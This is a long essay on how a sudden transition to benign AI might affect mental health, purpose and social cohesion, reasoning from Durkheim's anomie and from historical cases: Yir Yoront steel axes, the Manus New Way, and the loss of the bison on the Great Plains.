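# Human wellbeing during abrupt transitions to a world shaped by benign AI

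## The question and what past cases can show

Advanced AI may change how people work, learn and spend their days within a few years. Most research on its dangers concerns AI systems that act against people's wishes, or people who use AI to do harm. A smaller literature in philosophy, psychology and sociology covers the case where AI works as intended and nobody uses it to do harm. The world gets richer in this case, but people may still suffer because so much of their lives changes so quickly.

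How would an abrupt transition to a world shaped by benign AI affect people's mental health, sense of purpose and social cohesion? Benign AI here means AI that reliably serves the people it affects, so any harm comes from the change itself and not from hostile or disobedient systems. A transition is abrupt if most of the change in how people live and work happens within years or one generation. Social cohesion is the trust, mutual help and shared rules that hold a community together.

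*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), by Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, lists five kinds of AI risk: AI systems with dangerous aims of their own, people using AI for destruction, people using it to seize power, economic disruption, and "indirect effects" that follow from success itself. The question here covers all the indirect effects but only one part of economic disruption, the loss of the job itself. It leaves out poverty after a lost wage, a serious but familiar harm, by assuming that people keep a decent income. Benign AI rules out dangerous aims by definition, and it rules out misuse because an AI that somebody turns on other people does not serve the people it affects. The assumption about income is generous, perhaps too generous, but it is useful because if people did badly even with a secure income, redistribution alone would not protect them.

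### Who has raised it

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what would give life meaning if everything went right. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which human paid work is no longer needed, from deep redundancy, in which almost no human effort serves any practical purpose. In a review of the book, Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that even exercise and study would lose their point if tiny machines could keep people fit while they slept and AI could write knowledge directly into their brains. Bostrom treats shallow redundancy as the easier problem and answers it with a leisure culture, which would educate people to live well through hobbies, conversation, art, sport and spiritual life. For deep redundancy, he relies on far richer experience and on "artificial purpose", meaning tasks that AI would design for people. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never works out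 how to weigh such pleasures against a loss of meaning, so readers cannot tell whether the trade is worth making. Bostrom also writes mainly about life after a leisure culture exists. Building one would presumably take a long time, which leaves a more practical gap for the question of abrupt transitions.

Amodei, who considers a substantial slowdown of AI untenable, addresses the transition more directly. He imagines a society that has dealt with all the other risks and gets a century of progress in a decade. People might still become something like addicted to AI systems, or let an AI tell them what to do at every moment and end up with a "good" life that lacks freedom or any pride of accomplishment. He offers these as examples of what to watch for, not as forecasts. He is fairly hopeful about purpose, because people do not have to be the best in the world at something to find it worth doing.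 He concludes that society needs to break the link between economic value and self-worth, but grants that it could handle this badly. *AI and the Transition Paradox*, an essay by the philosopher Aksel Braanen Sterri, shows why this might be hard, since people would lose both their wages and whatever meaning, mastery, belonging and status they got from their work.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, by contrast, argues in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that people can adapt to almost anything, though he expects whole classes of jobs to go away and calls this very hard. He reasons that people found new things to do and want after the Industrial Revolution, and that most users of today's AI got over the initial shock quickly. He also expects wealth to grow so fast that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*,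 replies that adaptation has limits. He argues that earlier machines were tools, so people could move on to work the tools could not do, but if AI does everything better, it will do the new jobs too.

Both may be overlooking the questions that matter most for wellbeing, which are how long adaptation takes and how much it harms the people who live through it. Altman's claim is about societies over decades, and it would still be true if a society adapted over fifty years but many of the people who were adults at the start never did. Past cases can provide evidence on these questions.

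According to the gradual disempowerment argument, states, firms and other institutions have served people fairly well because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, decision-makers and creators. On this view, as machines become cheaper and better in these roles, institutions need people less and stop serving human interests, without any AI seizing power. Amodei similarly argues that democracy depends partly on an economy that cannot run without the population at large. This could happen even if AI is benign. Each AI system could serve its users faithfully while the institutions around them stopped serving their interests, and the income that the question assumes is secure would then no longer be secure.

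Some strain may reach people who never use AI. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) propose that AI loosens the criteria people use to orient themselves. They describe three parts of this vertigo: a sudden doubt about what kinds of minds and things exist, a loss of agreement about whom to trust as a source of truth, and a constant feeling that something huge is about to happen. Conversations with chatbots can bring this on, and they think news, marketing and talk among friends can too. They illustrate the idea with a hypothetical household and offer it as a way of thinking, not a diagnosis. The paper doesn't show how many people feel this way, or how badly.

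### Measuring wellbeing

Wellbeing is how well people's lives go for them. Researchers measure it by asking people how satisfied they are with life, often on a scale from 0 to 10, and whether life feels meaningful, and by counting cases of mental illness and deaths. One of these measures can improve while another worsens.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, everyone rates their life at 6. A fast change raises 900 of them to 7 and lowers the other 100 to 2. The average rises from 6 to 6.5, so a satisfaction survey correctly records an improvement. Depression and suicide may well rise in the same year, because both depend heavily on the least satisfied people.

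There are also more ordinary reasons for disagreement. Better medicine can cut deaths from infection in the same decade that suicide rises. Doctors at a new clinic may diagnose depression that previously went unrecorded. Satisfaction surveys did not exist for most of history, so the evidence for older cases comes from deaths and what observers happened to notice. Suicide is prominent in this literature partly because officials counted it. It is rare, so a change in its rate is better evidence about the worst-off than about everyone else.

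### Two theories of why fast change hurts

The idea that good fortune can do damage goes back at least to the French sociologist Émile Durkheim. The key term in Durkheim's *Suicide* (1897) is anomie, a state in which shared norms no longer guide what people may want or expect. Durkheim argues that human wants, unlike an animal's hunger, have no natural limit, so a person left alone with them would never be satisfied. Society sets the limit. People share a rough idea of what a labourer, a clerk or a rich man may fairly hope for, and most accept it and live contentedly within it. A sudden loss of wealth pushes people below the level they have learned to expect. A sudden gain undermines the shared idea itself, since nobody yet knows what is reasonable to hope for in the new conditions, and "time is required for the public conscience to reclassify men and things." Until that happens, people want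 more than anyone can get. Durkheim therefore expected suicide to rise after both painful crises and "beneficent but abrupt transitions."

His best example is Italy after unification in 1870. Wages rose by an estimated 35 percent between 1873 and 1889, and bread got cheaper. Suicides rose from 29 per million people a year in 1864–70 to 40.6 in 1877. That is about 12 extra deaths per million, so the great majority of Italians could have been better off even as the suicide rate rose by 40 percent.

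The figures support Durkheim's argument less well than he suggests. The Italian rate had already reached 36 by 1873, when his wage estimate begins, so most of the climb came before the wage gain he documents. For Prussia, he reports a 90 percent rise in suicides between 1875 and 1886 and connects it with the prosperity that followed German unification. But the first harmful crash in his chapter, in 1873–74, struck Frankfurt as well as Vienna, so the Prussian rise started just after a crash and is poor evidence about booms.

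Sociologists still argue over Durkheim's theory. Abrutyn (2026), in *The Myths and the Messiness of Durkheim's Suicide*, complains that textbooks teach these nineteenth-century hypotheses as laws even though they have fared poorly in a century of testing. Critics also say the theory commits the ecological fallacy, which means inferring the causes of individual deaths from the rates of whole regions. Abrutyn, who studies suicide, thinks the theory works better when applied to particular places and networks of relationships. The theory does not settle whether sudden gains hurt people, but it offers a mechanism and a prediction that other cases can test. Durkheim also held that trade and industry are in permanent anomie because change there never stops. If AI keeps improving year after year, people may never get a pause in which to form a new scale of expectations.

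The other theory comes from research on acculturation, the change that follows when groups with different cultures come into continuous first-hand contact. Acculturative stress is the psychological strain of having to adapt to another culture. The psychologist John Berry and colleagues defined it more narrowly, as a decline in psychological, bodily or social health that evidence ties systematically to acculturation (quoted in *Acculturative Stress among Arab Students in Israel*). People often gain from a new culture, and Berry's model explains why some do and others fall ill. A person judges whether new demands are manageable. Someone who sees a serious crisis and doubts they can cope experiences stress, which wears them down more the longer it lasts, according to the review *The relationship between acculturative stress and psychological outcomes in international students*. This can lead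 to anxiety, depression and physical complaints.

Durkheim attributes the trouble to a shortage of rules, while Berry attributes it to the effort of living under unfamiliar ones. A migrant or a foreign student enters a society whose members already know how to live in it. Nobody has yet lived in a world of benign superhuman AI, so there is no host culture to learn from. Durkheim's anomie therefore seems to fit better, at least in the early years. Berry's acculturative stress becomes more relevant where some groups move ahead and others have to follow.

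### The argument from past cases

Nobody can run the experiment in advance, so the evidence has to come from communities that have already changed fast. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Some communities have gone through abrupt transitions, and records show what happened to their health, their deaths and their cohesion.
2. In some of them wellbeing fell further than hunger, disease and violence can explain.
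3. The rest of the fall came from features of the change itself, such as its speed or the disappearance of roles that had given people standing.
4. An abrupt transition to benign AI would have the same features.
5. So, unless something offsets them, it would do similar damage.

No one disputes that such records exist, though they probably overrepresent disasters, since a community that adjusts quietly attracts fewer writers. Whether wellbeing fell further than material hardship explains is a factual question to check in each case. The step about causes is the hardest, because several changes usually happened at once and there are few cases. Altman would reject the step about AI, and he has some grounds. Amodei hopes that people can use AI itself to foresee and prevent these problems, and no past community had such help.

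There is also an unstated premise that what happened to particular peoples could happen to anyone. The philosopher Jonathan Lear defends it in *Radical Hope*, a book about the Crow of the western United States and the end of their hunting life. Lear calls the possibility of cultural collapse a vulnerability "that affects us all insofar as we are human" (quoted in Webb, 2025, *Radical hope and anti-anti-utopianism in the post-apocalyptic academy*). That seems right, but it establishes only that collapse is possible for anyone. It leaves open how likely collapse is for a rich industrial society with many overlapping ways of life.

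Very little published work makes the comparison with AI directly. *On Preservation*, an editorial in the literary magazine The Point, argues that AI could make the idea of merit unintelligible by blurring whose work is whose, just as the Crow lost the conditions under which their honours for bravery made sense. It also says the comparison misleads in one respect, because the Crow lost one way of life, whereas some AI enthusiasts would give up human judgment and imagination altogether. *The True Danger of AI*, a popular essay on HackerNoon, treats the collapse of Indigenous cultures after contact as a forecast for everyone, but cites no study for its central claim that loss of purpose came before population decline and made it worse. *AI is Anti-Indigenous* (King, 2026), written for an Indigenous land trust, instead describes AI itself as the new colonial force, with Indigenous communities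 among those it harms.

More often, writers compare AI with earlier technologies. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), for example, compares it with the Industrial Revolution and the technological revolutions of the past fifty years. Such comparisons are useful for economics but less useful for a question about speed, because industrialization spread over several generations. There is also little direct evidence on AI. The review *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) found many studies of AI in medicine but far fewer of how AI affects people's own sense of wellbeing, and called for studies that follow people over time.

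### The main objection, and what to record

Most contact between industrial and non-industrial peoples came with conquest, epidemics and the seizure of land. Losing relatives and a food supply can explain despair without a theory of anomie. HackerNoon concedes that AI will almost certainly bring nothing like the 90 percent die-off that struck some Indigenous populations, but asserts that the psychological mechanism is unchanged. A die-off of that size makes it impossible to tell whether there was a separate psychological mechanism, or how much effect it had. The case of the Crow, the subject of Lear's *Radical Hope*, helps only a little in separating these causes. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books points out that many Crow survived while their culture did not, so the loss of a culture is different from the killing of a people. The two can still happen together, and the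 Crow also suffered hunger and confinement.

This objection defeats any argument based only on conquered peoples, however many it includes, but it is much weaker against a comparison of cases that differ in the relevant respects. Denmark modernized Greenland after the Second World War without a war or mass deaths. East Germans joined a far richer state after a free election. South Korea industrialized under its own government. On Manus, an island north of New Guinea, villagers remade their own way of life. If people suffered badly in places without conquest or hunger, those cannot be the whole explanation elsewhere, and if people did well after a change that was just as fast, speed alone is not enough to cause harm. The comparison can therefore test simple claims, and rule out some of them, such as that fast change always harms people or that money always makes up for the harm. It cannot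 give precise estimates, because there are few cases and any two of them differ in more than one way.

For such a comparison to work, every case needs the same five facts:

- How fast the change came. On Durkheim's account, harm should grow as the time for new norms to form gets shorter.
- Who chose it: the people themselves, their own government, or outsiders. People may bear a disruption they wanted better than one that others imposed, though even a chosen change can have consequences that nobody chose.
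- Whether people gained or lost materially. Cases of gain are the most informative about benign AI, because poverty cannot account for what went wrong in them.
- Which roles disappeared, and whose. A hunter or a factory worker whose skill nobody needs loses the latent functions of work, the things a job gives besides pay.
- What carried on from before, such as language, family, belief and control over local institutions. Researchers on Indigenous health speak of cultural continuity. Studies of migrants point the same way: Sam and Berry (2010), in *Acculturation*, report that people who keep up their heritage culture while joining the wider society often adapt better than those who hold to only one of the two, or to neither. That is a correlation, and people who cope well may simply find it easier to do both.

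An abrupt transition to benign AI would bring large material gains and remove a great many roles, and a fairly small number of companies and governments would make most of the choices. It is much harder to guess what would stay the same. Altman expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, and he is very likely right. It is harder to know whether those things would be enough to sustain people once their work is gone.

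## Steel axes among the Yir Yoront and chosen change in Manus

In the 1950s, two American anthropologists published well-known studies of sudden change that reached almost opposite conclusions. Lauriston Sharp (1952), in *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians*, argued that a better tool, the steel axe, was helping to destroy the culture of the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people of northern Australia. Margaret Mead (1956), in *New Lives for Old*, argued that people in Manus, in the Admiralty Islands north of New Guinea, had replaced most of their way of life within a generation and were better off for it.

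Outsiders had brought useful goods to both the Yir Yoront and the people of Manus. Missionaries decided which of the Yir Yoront got steel axes, but in Manus a local leader and his followers decided how to respond to the wealth they had seen. These two cases are therefore a reasonable place to look for evidence on whether control over a change matters more than its speed. In both places another researcher stayed on or returned later, which is rare in this literature.

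### Who owned the stone axe

According to *Goods and Gods*, a follow-up study by John Taylor, Sharp spent 29 months between 1933 and 1935 on the western side of Cape York Peninsula, with groups who still lived on their own land. They lived by hunting and gathering and needed axes to get food, build shelters and cut firewood, but their country had no stone suitable for the blades. In Sharp's account, as summarized in Alfred Métraux's *The Revolution of the Ax*, men got the stone from other groups in exchange for spears tipped with stingray barbs. Trading partners met at the large initiation ceremonies, and the chance to trade was one reason to go.

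Men owned the axes, and only men made and traded them. Women used them most, but a woman had to borrow one from her husband, father or uncle, and strict rules determined whom she could ask. Young men, who had no part in the trade, had to ask their elders. Public Anthropology's *Human Organization 1952*, a collection of article abstracts, adds that the borrowing followed fixed pairs of relatives, in which sex, age and kinship determined who owed what to whom. So a routine request for an axe also acknowledged the owner's standing.

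The stone axe also had a place in religion. Each clan had totems, which were animals, tools, kinds of weather and other things that myths connected with the clan and its land. The stone axe was a totem of the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan. People saw their actions as repeating what ancestors had done at the beginning of time, so the axe's place in daily life came from myth. Sharp thought this system made clans seem permanent, because it tied them to land and totems that stay the same while clans grow, shrink and die out.

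### What Sharp saw and what he predicted

The missionaries gave out steel axes as wages or presents, and groups far from any mission soon got them by barter. Steel made the work easier. Métraux, following Sharp, complains that the Yir Yoront spent the time they saved on sleep, but extra sleep is little evidence of harm.

The missionaries caused the trouble by giving axes to women and young men, who until then had to borrow them from husbands and elders. Older men, who found it harder to go to the mission for handouts, sometimes had to borrow from women and youths. For the first time, people used the word for axe with a feminine possessive. Since nobody needed stone any more, trading partners had less reason to meet, and the initiation ceremonies lost some of their appeal. Theft increased. People also disagreed about where the new axe fitted among the totems. Some assigned it to a clan associated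 with white ghosts, because white people had brought it, but the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan claimed it, saying axes were already theirs.

Sharp then predicted that the Yir Yoront would be unable to make myths fast enough to account for the axe and the other new things around them, and that they would give up their totemic beliefs entirely. The steel axe, he wrote, was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system" (quoted in Taylor). He expected more sorcery, or else withdrawal and apathy, and thought missionaries might then help to build a new culture. He based the forecast of apathy on Aboriginal groups further south, where he had seen it.

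Sharp could observe who owned axes, who borrowed them and which clans disagreed. The decline of trade and of the elders' authority is less certain, because establishing it requires a comparison with an earlier period. The Church of England had founded its mission at Kowanyama, to the south, in 1915, eighteen years before he arrived, so he probably had to reconstruct much of the old order from what people told him. Older men who had lost out from the change may have remembered that order as more stable than it was.

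We also cannot learn from Sharp's study what steel axes would have done on their own. The Yir Yoront seem to have faced more than one new thing, although Métraux says his cases are valuable because each involved only one. *Of acts and axes* (Taylor, 1984) describes a party of armed stockmen who drove cattle through the region in the nineteenth century and killed at least 30 people in one clash near the Mitchell River. Cattle stations took up large areas around the lower Mitchell from the 1880s. Sharp himself chose the axe to represent all of Western material culture.

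People who retold the study tended to drop these qualifications. Sharp had forecast the end of the totemic system, but they wrote as if it had already begun. By 1959 Métraux was writing that the Yir Yoront were in decline and their totemic system decayed. In lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, the "culture began to disintegrate" after the missionaries handed out axes.

### What happened to the people Sharp studied

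Taylor went to find out whether Sharp's prediction had come true. In 1938, three years after Sharp left, Anglicans had founded a settlement at Edward River, and some of the Yir Yoront and their neighbours had moved there. By 1968 about 280 people lived there. The mission's records seemed to confirm the prediction. By 1967 about 270 people had been baptised, the chaplains were holding daily services, and one of them had translated the Creed into a local language.

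But when Taylor arrived in 1968, shortly after the state government took over the settlement, the totemic beliefs had survived, although church attendance had collapsed. Adults and children could recite their main totems without hesitation. Taylor could map the totemic sites and match some to Sharp's maps. Men still owned the axes, and women still had to borrow them.

People had fitted new things into old stories. In one clan's myth, two brothers set fire to a huge grass hut full of sleeping people. Taylor thinks someone added a few sentences at the end, in which those who jumped out unburnt became white people and those with worse burns became the ancestors of other peoples. People also didn't think every new object needed a local story. When Taylor asked a man where the mythical site for wild pigs was, the man replied that there must be one somewhere and that it probably belonged to a white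 man.

They also invented rituals. By custom, people closed off the place where someone had died. At first they could abandon the dead person's house, because it was only timber and palm thatch, but this became impractical when the government supplied prefabricated houses. So the community developed a "house opening," with public grieving, a feast and dances, after which another family could move in. The ceremony drew on older mourning customs, dances from the initiation rites and the example of Torres Strait Islanders.

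Taylor traces Sharp's error to a single clan. It had about 40 members and more than 220 totems, including parts of the body, emotions and activities, and it shared fewer than 8 percent of them with other clans. If the other 25 clans Sharp studied had similar lists, the whole system would have covered some 5,000 items, or nearly everything in the known world. A system that complete would have been threatened when Europeans arrived with thousands of things it did not include. Taylor never managed to collect a list nearly as long as that clan's, although he did not try with its present-day members. He thinks totems are better understood as labels for mythical events at particular places, which support a clan's claim to its land. New goods do not threaten such a system. On his reading, the anxiety Sharp noticed was a short-lived worry about getting a regular supply of European goods, and people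 dealt with it by inviting the Anglicans to set up a mission.

Taylor's evidence seems to refute Sharp's prediction of total collapse, but some of what Sharp thought vulnerable did disappear. The settlement held its last initiation ceremony in 1946, and once a store supplied most of people's food, they stopped performing the rites meant to keep food species plentiful.

More importantly for wellbeing, the culture's survival did not keep people safe. By 1988 Edward River had widespread alcohol abuse, rape, theft, neglect of children and old people, and fights that quite often ended in homicide. Taylor does not try to explain what caused these problems, but he reports that when drinking led to trouble, people told each other, "We don't have the story for that thing." This is close to Durkheim's idea of anomie, since alcohol had become available before people shared any rules for using it.

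Taylor's thesis points to another possible factor, which is how little control people at Edward River had over their own institutions. The Queensland government had expected Edward River to become an ordinary country town that ran its own affairs, but the community still depended on outside managers in the 1970s, even though its people had kept much of their past. The distinction between keeping the past and controlling institutions also matters for suicide rates among First Nations in British Columbia.

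### The same tool in South America

Métraux also describes several South American peoples who acquired steel axes, with different results. The anthropologist Allan Holmberg gave axes to some of the Siriono, a very poor people in eastern Bolivia, to see what would happen. An axe raised the number of palm hearts a person could extract in a day from about one, using a wooden pole, to half a dozen. Within a year, the owners had gardens and surplus food to trade. They could also get much more wild honey, from which the Siriono made an alcoholic drink. The Siriono now drank more often, people who had received no axe used the occasions to insult and beat those who had, and the band's unity broke down.

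The Chokleng of southern Brazil got their first axes by killing the white men in a forest camp. Jealous Chokleng then wounded or killed the new owners, and other tribes attacked the Chokleng to steal the axes. Their quarrels weakened them, and they eventually had to submit to the whites.

The Tupari, who also live in Brazil, told the ethnographer Franz Caspar that they got on much better with each other after they acquired axes, because everyone could eat and nobody envied the good hunters. They had earned their axes by working for rubber collectors, and the workers brought home diseases that killed a large share of the population. The survivors may have got on better partly for other reasons. Still, if their report is accurate, a sudden increase in productivity does not always divide a community.

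Control over how the axes were obtained does not explain these differences. The Tupari and the Chokleng both got theirs by their own efforts, but only the Tupari reported more harmony. Envious people turned on those who had axes among both the Siriono, who were given theirs by a visitor, and the Chokleng, who seized theirs in raids.

### Manus before and after the war

Mead first worked in Manus in 1928 with her fellow anthropologist Reo Fortune. They lived among Titan speakers, a seafaring people whose houses stood on stilts over lagoons. CDAMM's *The Paliau Movement*, a 2025 encyclopedia entry by the anthropologist Michael French Smith, describes how the Titan economy centred on marriage. At several large ceremonies during a marriage, the bride's relatives gave food and the groom's gave durable goods such as shell and dogs'-teeth ornaments. No couple could afford this alone, so older kin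 financed it, and husband and wife often spent years working off the debt. Mead called her chapter on this system "an economic treadmill." The Titan speakers believed that the ghost of a recently dead kinsman watched over each household and punished moral lapses, including unpaid debts, with illness.

The Second World War brought a vast Allied base to the eastern end of Manus. The islanders saw more equipment and food than they had thought possible. According to the Kirkus review of *New Lives for Old*, Mead was also struck by the impression American soldiers made through their generosity and concern for individuals.

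In October 1946, Paliau Maloat came home to the small island of Baluan. He had grown up an orphan, on poor terms with the relatives who raised him, and had become the highest-ranking local member of the colonial police. He had long disliked the marriage exchanges. They left people hungry and exhausted, and he thought this explained the illness that followed better than ghosts did. Elders also took the wages that young men brought home from work abroad and spent them on the exchanges. Paliau's plan, which he called the New Way, was to abolish the exchanges and hereditary rank, treat men and women as equals, and merge small villages into larger ones where the three main ethnic groups of Manus would live together. Many high-ranking elders opposed it, but he persuaded most of the others who heard him.

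When Mead returned in 1953, Pere, the village she had known, had moved onto land and merged with several others. In a passage Roger Sandall reproduces, she describes people with an "enthusiasm for law" who were trying to build a democratic community, educate their children, care for the old and sick, and end ancient hostilities with neighbouring tribes.

### Mead's case for changing everything at once

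From this, Mead developed a theory that favours rapid cultural change over piecemeal change. She reasoned that because customs depend on one another, a people may find it easier to replace the whole pattern together than to replace one part and fit it to the rest.

The marriage exchanges show why this could be true. Suppose one young couple had opted out in 1928. They would have defaulted on their debts, lost their standing in the village and, as everyone believed, invited illness from the household ghost. A returning worker who kept his wages would have been in similar trouble with his elders. But if the whole village stops the exchanges at once, nobody is left to collect the debts, and if it also sets up a council and a new kind of village, people have other ways to gain respect. The Yir Yoront, by contrast, had new axes but kept the old rules about who could own one, so every gift of an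 axe to a woman or a young man broke a rule that everyone still knew.

This contradicts the usual argument for slower change, which assumes that people cope better with small steps. But it depends on someone having a complete alternative that people can understand, on most of them wanting it, and on their moving at about the same time. Mead gave much of the credit to events that nobody could have arranged. In one chapter she calls the arrival of the American army "the unforeseeable," and in another she calls Paliau "the man who met the hour." Her theory needs both, so it is not much of a guide for communities without such an event or such a leader.

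### What Mead missed

Four months after Paliau came home, an episode that people called the Noise interrupted the reforms. A man named Wapei, in a village about 70 kilometres from Baluan, announced that Jesus had spoken to him in a dream. He said the dead would return within days, bringing all the wealth that white people enjoyed, and nobody would then work hard, fall ill or die. To prepare, people should stop fishing and gardening, fast, and destroy their possessions. Some smashed their canoes, which were nearly indispensable to the seafaring Titan. Many shook violently. When the second deadline passed, one of Wapei's brothers killed him, as Wapei had asked him to do if the prophecy failed. The Noise still spread to other villages, took almost three months to die out, and left many people hungry and exhausted.

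Mead treated this as an anomaly. CDAMM disagrees, based mainly on research by Theodore Schwartz, who came to Manus as Mead's assistant in 1953 and studied it until 1995. Paliau taught that Jesus had shown him the New Way in a dream, and that missionaries and colonial governments were hiding the full truth of Christianity, which was also the secret of white wealth. Many of his followers expected the reforms to end in a miracle, and these hopes were probably essential to his success.

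Mead also missed a second episode during her stay. In December 1952, a message from a ghost had persuaded some villagers that the ancestors would return if the living gathered their bones and reburied them in new cemeteries. Participants in Pere and the nearby village of Bunai held séances, which the New Way had supposedly abolished, and kept them secret from Mead. Her restudy lasted only six months (National Academy of Sciences memoir, 2024). Schwartz and another assistant, Lenora Shargo, stayed on after she left, and Shargo heard about the séances in March 1954. Some months earlier, Schwartz had photographed a procession carrying boxes of bones without understanding what it was. He later published a detailed history, *The Paliau movement in the Admiralty Islands, 1946-1954* (1962). Pacific Affairs' *Like Fire*, a review of a 2021 book by Schwartz and Smith, calls the movement "millenarian,"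 meaning that its followers expected a sudden, supernatural transformation of the world.

Mead was right that the reforms were real. People moved, merged their villages and elected leaders, and they later made Paliau president of their council and twice sent him to the territory's new House of Assembly. But her claim that they had replaced a whole way of life is much harder to maintain. Before the war, people took good health and prosperity as signs that a household was on good terms with its ghost. Under the New Way, Paliau taught that impure thoughts caused illness and that pure ones would bring mastery of the material world. The connection between right conduct, health and wealth had carried over almost intact, which may be one reason people could accept so many other changes so quickly.

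By 1928, Manus had already been under German and then Australian rule, and rice, canned goods and colonial money had become part of the marriage exchanges. Many people had been thinking about the unfairness of the old system for years before Paliau gave them a plan.

The Noise also looks like the kind of reaction Durkheim predicted. People had suddenly seen wealth far beyond anything they had learned to expect, and for a time some would settle for nothing less. The base cannot be the whole explanation, since people across the territory held similar beliefs about white wealth, even where there was no such base. Even so, the episode shows that people who embrace a change can form expectations it cannot meet, and suffer for it. Milder disappointments followed over the next 25 years. The new councils did not deliver what villagers had hoped for, and Paliau lost his seat in the assembly in 1972.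 Late in life he led a fully millenarian movement whose programme called for a return to parts of the old culture he had spent his career attacking. Many people in Manus who want nothing to do with that movement still credit him with teaching self-help and organizing people far beyond the clan and village.

### Speed, control and completeness

Manus changed faster. Most of the New Way was in place within seven years, whereas steel axes and other goods had been reaching the Yir Yoront for perhaps two decades before Sharp arrived. If speed were enough to cause harm, Manus should have done worse, and there is no recorded evidence that it did. But the record is poor, because nobody measured depression, suicide or life satisfaction in either place. The observations also come from different stages of the two transitions. Mead saw Pere seven years after the reforms began, when hopes were still high,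 while Taylor's bleakest observations come from 1988, fifty years after the settlement at Edward River began. The contrast might look different if someone had counted assaults and drinking in Manus in the 1990s.

People in Manus had more control over change than the Yir Yoront, but the difference is smaller than it first appears. Nobody in Manus chose colonial rule, the war or the base, and the elders who lost their position did not choose the New Way. The people of Edward River did ask for a mission. Spicer, in *Human Problems in Technological Change*, a casebook that included Sharp's study, observes that people resist changes that others force on them. The Yir Yoront, however, wanted steel axes and did not resist them, though they had no say in who would get them. The clearest difference came later, when people in Manus were electing their own leaders while outsiders still managed Edward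 River.

Both communities gained materially, and in both, older men lost the most. Their authority had rested on controlling something others needed, which was axes among the Yir Yoront and the means to marry in Manus. In Manus, younger people openly rejected that authority as unfair and created new positions that some of them could fill. Among the Yir Yoront, gifts of steel axes weakened it as a side effect, and the missionaries offered the old men nothing in exchange. Benign AI could do something similar to anyone whose standing depends on others needing their help.

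Mead's own explanation, that people adapt more easily when everything changes together, fits the comparison worst. The move to Edward River in 1938 also changed nearly everything at once. Under the direction of outsiders, people changed where they lived, what they ate and whom they answered to, and fifty years later the community was in serious trouble. They made their most successful changes there, such as the house openings and the additions to their myths, piece by piece and on their own initiative. This suggests that who directs a change matters more than whether it comes all at once, though two communities with such different histories are only weak evidence.

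## The loss of the bison on the Great Plains

The Yir Yoront and the people of Manus both had more goods after their transitions, but the bison-hunting nations of the Great Plains lost most of what they lived on, in many places in little more than ten years. Commercial hunters destroyed the herds for their hides, the US Army encouraged the killing, and hunger followed. Because people suffered so much hardship at once, we can't learn from this case how people respond to a fast change that leaves them fed and safe.

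The loss of the bison is still useful evidence about lost roles. Much of the honour and much of the other work in these societies depended on the bison hunt, which disappeared completely. Economists have compared the nations that lost the hunt with other Native American nations over more than a century. Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006), which is about this case, is probably the best-known account of what it means for a role to become impossible.

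### What the bison supplied

Some of these peoples had hunted bison for at least 10,000 years, according to *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes on the Great Plains* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2023; published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2024). They ate the meat, turned hides into clothing, blankets and shelter, and made tools from the bones and bags from the stomachs. They also mixed dried meat with fat and berries to make pemmican, which kept for years and fed them through shortages. Before horses arrived, whole communities drove herds over cliffs together, and women did most of the skinning and tanning. These nations were among the richest in North America, and their people were among the tallest in the world.

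Bison herds east of the Mississippi shrank slowly as settlers moved west, but those on the plains disappeared much faster. A railway opened up the interior in 1869, and in 1871 tanners in England and Germany found a way to make commercial leather from bison hides. By one estimate, the United States shipped a million hides to France and England in 1875. The southern herd was gone by 1879 and the northern one by 1883, leaving fewer than 500 of roughly 8 million animals.

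Few people seem to have expected this. In an earlier version of the same paper, Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2019) retell the story of some Comanche men who left their reservation in the spring of 1878 for a traditional hunt. The men had heard about the hide hunters but never doubted that there were herds left. They found only carcasses and bones.

The hunting nations had no say in the loss of the bison. Several of them gave up large areas of land in treaties of the late 1860s in return for payments and an exclusive right to hunt the herds. The government did not protect that right. Many commanders believed that Native people would never really settle on reservations while there were bison to hunt, and generals encouraged their troops to shoot the animals for food, sport or practice. By the early 1880s people were eating their horses, spoiled food and old clothing. Some gathered bison bones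 from the plains and sold them for fertilizer.

### What happened to the people

Feir and colleagues measure the damage by comparing two groups of nations. Those in the first group used bison as a main food and had land that overlapped the area of the rapid slaughter. Both conditions matter because some peoples, such as the Mandan, lived among the herds but relied mostly on farming. Those in the second group never depended on bison. The main nation-level data cover 23 nations in the first group and 106 in the second.

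To measure the early effects, the economists use height, which reflects food and illness in childhood. Around the 1890s, a team under the anthropologist Franz Boas measured Native Americans across the continent, and the economists could use records for nearly 9,000 of them. The bison nations started out about 2.7 cm taller, so the economists compare changes in height rather than average heights, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose people born after the bison were gone were 1 cm shorter for their age than older cohorts in the comparison nations, but 3.6 cm shorter in the bison nations. The estimated effect would be the difference, 2.6 cm. The economists count people born after 1886 as growing up without bison, since the last herds disappeared in 1883 and pemmican could last about three more years.

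The main estimate is a relative decline in height of 2.6 cm, roughly the whole of the bison nations' earlier advantage. It ranges from 1.8 to 2.9 cm depending on the ages, sexes and controls included. The method assumes that heights in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. They did so roughly among people born before the slaughter, though the bison nations may have been gaining slightly. Boas could measure only survivors, so the true effect was larger if the children who died would have been short.

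In the 1900 census, mothers from bison nations reported that 76 percent of their children had survived, against 83 percent in the comparison nations. Adjusting for age, geography, culture and contact with settlers widens the gap to 10 percentage points, and it is about 16 points among mothers born after the slaughter began. The census figures are weaker evidence than the heights in one respect, because no earlier census shows whether the groups already differed.

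The same census provides the most direct evidence on roles. In bison nations, 52 percent of working-age men had an occupation, compared with 87 percent in the other nations. After adjustment, the difference is 19 points. It was 29.7 points in a draft by Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2022), so the exact size depends a good deal on the method. Men from bison nations who had an occupation worked in jobs of about the same rank as other Native men, so the damage was mostly that many men had no recognized work at all.

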